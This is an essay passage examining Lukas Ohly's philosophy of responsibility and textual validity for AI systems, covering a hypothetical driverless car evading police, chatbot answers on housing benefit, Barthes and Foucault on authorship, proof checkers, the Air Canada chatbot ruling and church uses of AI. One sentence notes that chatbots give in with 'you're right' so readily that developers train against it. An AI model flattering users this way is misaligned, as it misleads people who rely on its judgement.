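Applying Ohly's account to an imagined case, which is not his own, shows the account's scope. Suppose several of one company's driverless cars enter a construction closure on a freeway, and one tries to get around police cars holding back traffic. Nobody is hurt, and the company takes its cars off the freeways. No one at the company chose to have a car drive around the police.

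The car is not the author of the manoeuvre. It did something unexpected, but that alone is not a beginning in Arendt's sense. Several cars entered the closure. If they had had human drivers, we would ask each driver for an explanation. But these cars all run on the same driving software, so asking each one separately would be pointless, much as it is pointless to ask which of a language model's profiles is the real one. The passengers chose to travel, but they did not decide how the cars drove.

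That leaves the people who decided to send cars onto freeways without drivers. They did not choose this manoeuvre, but they could know that similar ones would occur. In an interview in the volume by Holischka and colleagues, the machine learning researcher Felix Voigtlaender explains that neural networks make different mistakes from people, such as when a self-driving car takes a blue lorry for the sky and drives into it. Someone who puts such a system on the road can expect strange mistakes without being able to predict each one. On Ohly's account, the company's managers would therefore be answerable for deploying the cars, for the precautions they took and for how quickly they stopped, and the officials who let the cars onto the freeways would be answerable for permitting it.

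Suppose the company can also show that its cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Ohly accepts such inductive evidence in technical matters, and driving is largely a technical matter, so this would be a strong reason to allow the cars. But on Ohly's view, people would still have to decide together which risks the public should accept and who may impose them.

In some cases, there may still be nobody to blame. If the managers and officials took every reasonable precaution and a car drove around the police anyway, then on Ohly's account someone would owe an explanation and a repair, but no one would have done wrong. Arendt counts forgiveness as a form of action, and we could at least forgive a human driver, but it makes no sense to forgive a car.

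## What is missing when a language model writes

A sentence about the law has little effect until people accept it, whereas a car that hits a cyclist injures him whatever anyone thinks. In his 2026 chapter on ChatGPT, in the volume by Holischka and colleagues, Ohly examines what this acceptance consists of and whether it matters that nobody vouches for the sentence.

### A question about housing benefit

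Ohly's example is a student who wants to know whether he can get housing benefit or has to apply for a state student grant first. He can ask someone who knows, search online or ask a language model. If all goes well, he gets the same correct answer each way, with a reference to the regulation, which he can read. Ohly calls this a chain of references. A statement has validity (*Geltung*) once people jointly recognise it as justified, and nobody can create validity just by asserting something. "ChatGPT wrote it" doesn't justify a statement any more than "my neurons produced the thought" does, although brain states did lead the well-informed person to her answer.

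Ohly adds a word puzzle. Suppose a player arranges words into sentences and happens to get one according to which students may apply for housing benefit whether or not they qualify for a grant. This is a good move in the game, which requires only grammatical German, but it gives the player no claim on the benefits office. (Under German law the sentence is usually false.)

Ohly accepts that a language model can produce valid sentences. If a text's validity does not depend on how it was produced, a model's answer can become valid once readers have checked its references and found them correct.

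According to Ohly, a language model cannot make a validity claim (*Geltungsanspruch*). When an adviser tells the student that he is entitled to the benefit, she demands that he recognise her statement as deserving validity. She cannot make it valid on her own, even by giving reasons, because each reason is a further claim that a stubborn listener could reject. This regress stops only because the listener has obligations too. If he replies that the regulation applies only in some federal states, or just that he doesn't understand, he makes a claim of his own and takes on part of the responsibility for reaching a valid answer.

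A model can cite the same regulation as the adviser, but it does not demand recognition and cannot share this responsibility. Ohly supports this by describing how conversations with a model end. He argues that the model always has the last word because the user cannot convince it and it cannot fall silent in agreement. The exchange stops when the user closes the program or reaches the daily limit.

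This evidence is poor. Chatbots write "you're right" so readily that developers have had to train them not to give in, and a developer could also make one stop replying once the user has made a good point. Ohly would presumably answer that such a concession is only more output. But then the endless talking proves nothing either, and his argument depends entirely on his claim that a model does not mean what it writes and cannot be responsible for it. Ohly himself asks whether he is once again appealing to the different ways in which people and machines process language, which he has just ruled out as a basis for validity.

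### The listener's share

The term "validity claim" comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, but Ohly knowingly uses it differently. As he reads Habermas, the speaker has to redeem her claim by giving reasons, and in making it she acknowledges a community that may ask for them, while the listeners at most have to recognise her right to make the claim. Ohly objects that the claim then remains the speaker's alone, so strictly speaking there is never any validity that everyone shares. In his own account, speaker and listeners answer for the claim together.

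If a claim requires a speaker, a language model is only what Ohly calls a justification machine, and the reasons it gives are not attached to any claim. But if listeners must do some of the work themselves, they may be able to reach validity even when nobody has spoken.

Ohly is a little unfair to Habermas. Under Habermas's discourse principle, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a practical discourse, so listeners have a larger role than Ohly allows. Still, Habermas does start from a speaker, and it is doubtful whether a chatbot's answer has one.

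### Reading without an author

In the call for papers for ZEVEDI's Darmstadt conference, *KI – Text und Geltung* (2023), the organisers were less interested in what text generators can do than in how crediting a machine with generating a text affects our idea of what a text is. Judging by its title, "As What Texts Appear", Ohly's chapter in the resulting book by Schreiber and Ohly approaches the question from the reader's side, moving from where a text comes from to what readers take it to be. The 2026 chapter contains an answer, which he develops from two French writers.

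In "The Death of the Author" (1967), the critic Roland Barthes attacked the practice of explaining a text by its author, as scholars do when they use Paul's life to interpret an obscure passage in one of his letters. Barthes wanted the reader to decide what a text means. Ohly finds three reasons for this in the essay. First, the idea of the author as a genius is modern. Ohly adds that it hardly fits the Bible, since anonymous editors compiled most of its books. Second, writers mix quotations rather than produce anything original, which in Ohly's view makes authors themselves only language models. Third, a text that does not intervene in events, such as a novel, becomes detached from its author in a way that a shouted warning about a red light does not. Ohly suspects that most scholarly papers are closer to novels, because so few of them change anything.

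Michel Foucault thought that publishers and institutions use authors' names to limit what others can say. A critic of Freud, for example, has to accept some of Freud's principles to count as writing about Freud at all. Ohly finds passages in which Foucault welcomes computer analysis and even translation machines, but Foucault assumed that scholars could inspect the procedure. Today's companies do not publish theirs, so Ohly argues that a language model, although it has no author in Foucault's sense, takes over the author's old role instead of freeing readers from it. He describes a circle in which people accept the output because it comes from the model and accept the model because of its output. Some developers do let anyone download their models, but nobody can tell from billions of numbers why a model wrote a particular sentence.

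Ohly accepts the death of the author but denies that validity disappears with the author. People who recognise something as a text cannot help taking it to mean something, even though they know that a machine calculated the words. They also find more in it than their own opinions, or they would have no reason to read it. The fact that the text makes a claim befalls them, in Ohly's sense, before they know what the claim is. Even a coded message they cannot decipher seems to mean something. The only exception is a reader who sees the letters as decoration.

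The literary scholar Hannes Bajohr suggests a rival explanation in *On Artificial and Post-artificial Texts*. He writes that readers bring a "standard expectation" to unknown texts, which has always included the assumption that a human wrote them, and asks how language models may change it. If readers feel that a text makes a claim on them only because they are used to human authors, the feeling could fade as they get used to machines, but Ohly's argument depends on it lasting.

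Understanding a sentence is also different from facing a claim. Someone learning French who reads "My brother lives in Lyon" in a grammar book understands it but feels no need to find out whether it is true. Ohly could say that the grammar book is a special case, in which we suspend the demand for recognition that normally comes with a sentence. But perhaps people can learn to read chatbots in the same way, so that the meaning of a machine's text would still befall them but the demand to recognise it would not.

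### Four groups of readers

Ohly's view leads to an odd situation. I cannot help reading a chatbot's text as a claim, but I know that nobody is making one, and I know that you know this too. You could reasonably refuse to take the text seriously, or read into it whatever suits you. Ohly concludes that shared validity requires readers to trust each other to be looking for it in earnest. He compares four situations:

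1. Two people read a text by a human author. One trusts the other, who suspects him of twisting the text to gain some advantage. No shared validity arises. Even when they give the same interpretation, the suspicious reader thinks that they agree only in appearance.
2. A group discusses a passage from the Bible. Some are not religious and some reject historical criticism, but they all accept each other as serious and competent readers. Here validity can arise.
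3. A lecturer and her students discuss an AI-written paper on the topic of their seminar. The paper itself asserts nothing, but some of them adopt what it contains and defend it. If they trust each other, validity can arise in the discussion, and they then locate it in the paper after the fact. Ohly compares this to the way people bring laws of nature to natural objects.
4. Someone reads a text, whoever wrote it, with a chatbot as a conversation partner. No validity arises between them. The reader may trust the chatbot as one trusts a dishwasher, but it cannot trust the reader. It can summarise, outline and paraphrase the text, and still the reader is alone with it.

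None of these cases depends on whether a human or a machine wrote the text, since the suspicious pair fail with a human author and the seminar succeeds with a machine.

I think the chatbot case is compatible with the housing-benefit example, even though the student in that example can ask a model, check the regulation and end up with a valid answer. Checking the regulation involves other people, who made it, apply it and can correct his reading of it. Ohly denies that the chatbot's agreement could take the place of theirs.

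The claim that readers must trust each other's motives is harder to accept. Like the suspicious reader, opposing lawyers usually assume that the other side is reading the statute to suit its client, but courts still arrive at interpretations that bind both sides. The lawyers trust the procedure and perhaps the judge. Ohly could count this as a form of mutual trust, but then readers can reach valid interpretations by relying on a well-designed procedure, which can include machines.

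### Is the model still a parrot?

Ohly calls language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues for systems that string words together based on how likely they are to occur together. In this view, a model cites the housing-benefit regulation because the citation is probable, not because the regulation is in force, and its texts refer only to other texts and to its own calculations.

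This was a reasonable description of the first ChatGPT, which could not look anything up. Many systems in 2026 search the web before they answer. If the rules change, such a system can find the new version and give a different answer, so its answer does depend on which rules are in force. It may misread the regulation or use an outdated page, but so may the adviser. Ohly might object that the system has only gone from one text to another, but so has the adviser, and Ohly himself describes validity as following references from text to text.

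Computer-checked proofs are a bigger problem for Ohly. A model writes a proof in a formal language, and a separate proof checker tests whether each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. If a step fails, the model can try again. AI systems have used this method to prove theorems that nobody had proved before. Probabilities may explain how the model found such a proof, but they have nothing to do with whether it is correct, just as the adviser's neurons have nothing to do with housing benefit. The process also ends naturally when the checker accepts the proof, so it does not fit Ohly's picture of a machine that talks until someone switches it off.

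The proofs also raise doubts about whether validity arises only between people. Ohly can reply that mathematicians chose the axioms, examined the checker and still have to interpret the formal statement to make sure it expresses the theorem they had in mind. But a theorem is still true if everyone ignores it, whereas Ohly remarks that the housing benefit regulation would lose its validity if nobody followed it or applied for the benefit any more. The difference is easy to overlook because he opens the chapter by tying validity to truth, then takes his example from law, where validity depends partly on recognition.

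Ohly's distinction between validity and a validity claim still holds, because it never depended on the view that language models are parrots. He says himself that how a text was produced does not settle whether it is valid. A better model will therefore produce more answers that can become valid, but this brings it no closer to claiming that they are. To show that a model makes such claims, one would have to show that it can be held to what it writes, and its use of web searches or proof checkers does not show this.

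### Why a missing claimant matters

If readers can establish the validity of a text even when nobody claims it is valid, it is not obvious why the missing claimant should matter. Ohly raises this question himself when he asks whether his distinction holds up. He answers that a claim makes speaker and listener responsible together, and that a model can neither demand nor fulfil this responsibility. This makes no difference for a single answer that someone has checked. For example, a student who has read the regulation knows as much about housing benefit as he would if the adviser had told him.

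The difference comes earlier, before the student has checked. In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), the philosopher Richard Moran distinguishes between treating someone's words as evidence and accepting her assurance that something is so. The adviser gives an assurance. If she turns out to be wrong, the student can ask her why, and she knew this when she spoke. With a model he has only its track record, as with a thermometer. A good track record is valuable, and the model's may well be better than the adviser's. But people cannot check most of what they learn from others, and the fewer assurances they get, the more they have to check or accept on statistics alone. Ohly does not put it this way, but it fits his fear that as machine-written text becomes common, people will lose their feeling for questions of validity and treat texts as carriers of data, which have to circulate to have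 effects, whether or not they are true.

Sometimes someone does make the claims in a language model's text. A company that puts a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions is making claims through it, whether it likes this or not. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about fares for bereaved relatives. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that, in effect, the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

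Ohly addresses his worry about the spread of machine-written text in *Ethik für ChatGPT* (2024). According to the publisher's description, the book begins at the university, with the questions of why students should still sit exams if a language model can stand in for them, and why professors should write papers if it can supposedly generate knowledge. In this scenario, people hand their communication over to machines and shut themselves out of it. Ohly argues that AI cannot read, understand or communicate, and that even "writing" means something different when a model does it. He compares what AI can do with communicative action and finds little overlap. In his view, people nevertheless endanger their ability to communicate and to form moral judgements when they compete with machines over texts, physical form and voice.

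Ohly claims that AI cannot read. In the 2026 chapter, citing the book, he explains that a model searches a text with an algorithm but does not grasp where the meaning is heading. The claim sounds absurd to anyone who has watched a model answer detailed questions about a long contract, but Ohly is describing what reading is like for the reader, so a good exam result would not change his mind. It also means he cannot use the claim to predict what models will get wrong.

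One of Ohly's examples is weak because it depends on the model writing badly. A student writes to her lecturer about an idea from a lecture and gets a strange, long-winded and noncommittal reply, which makes her wonder whether they are concerned with the same thing. Current models can write a short, specific reply, and she might be delighted with it. If she then learned that the lecturer never saw her email, the reply would be as good as before, but she would not have discussed her idea with the lecturer, which is what she wanted. This version supports Ohly better than his own because it holds even when the reply is well written.

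### What Ohly recommends

Ohly concludes that we should know in which areas an AI is exchanging texts with us and in which we are communicating with people. This is sensible for hotlines and complaint portals, but people and AI now write many texts together. Ohly quotes two historians who observe that when a model becomes a co-author, readers can no longer tell which statements belong to the person. A label such as "written with AI" would not help them much. On Ohly's own account, it would be more useful to know who takes responsibility for the text, since a lecturer who reads an AI-drafted reply, corrects it and signs it has made its claims her own.

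Ohly also wants people to cultivate discussion with one another, and to do so more intensively as more machine-written text circulates. They have to earn each other's trust as readers, which takes practice. He gives this task to the churches, which decide what they hold valid by deliberating together in synods. He warns them not to respond to rising costs and falling income by relying on digital assistants for religious practice, because he thinks they would be falling for an artificial illusion of validity.

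In a Swiss working paper on AI and the church, each.ch (2026) similarly warns that using AI to save time on church tasks can reduce spiritual depth and credibility in the long run. The Catholic theologians Lindermüller and Schlögl-Flierl, in *Ein Raum unendlicher Weite und Tiefe*, are more open to the technology. They ask whether an AI system extends people's ability to act, which they initially welcome, or limits it. Using a model to translate a sermon for refugees in the congregation would easily pass their test. I see no reason for Ohly to object either, since the translation brings more people into the discussion. He is concerned about uses like a chatbot that answers questions about faith at night because the parish has cut the pastor's post.

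So far, other theologians have built on Ohly's book more than they have criticized it. Tretter classes it, like the 2019 book, as foundational, so he does not assess its arguments in his review of works on particular uses of AI. He does cite it for the view that the term "religious AI" is questionable. He leaves foundational works to a companion article, *Theologische Ethik und Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

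Tretter also urges theologians to keep up with AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. An agent could fill in and submit the student's application for housing benefit. Its sentences would then intervene in events, like the shout about the red light, because the office would decide whether to pay based on them. But the application is in the student's name, so the office will write to him if the income figure is wrong.
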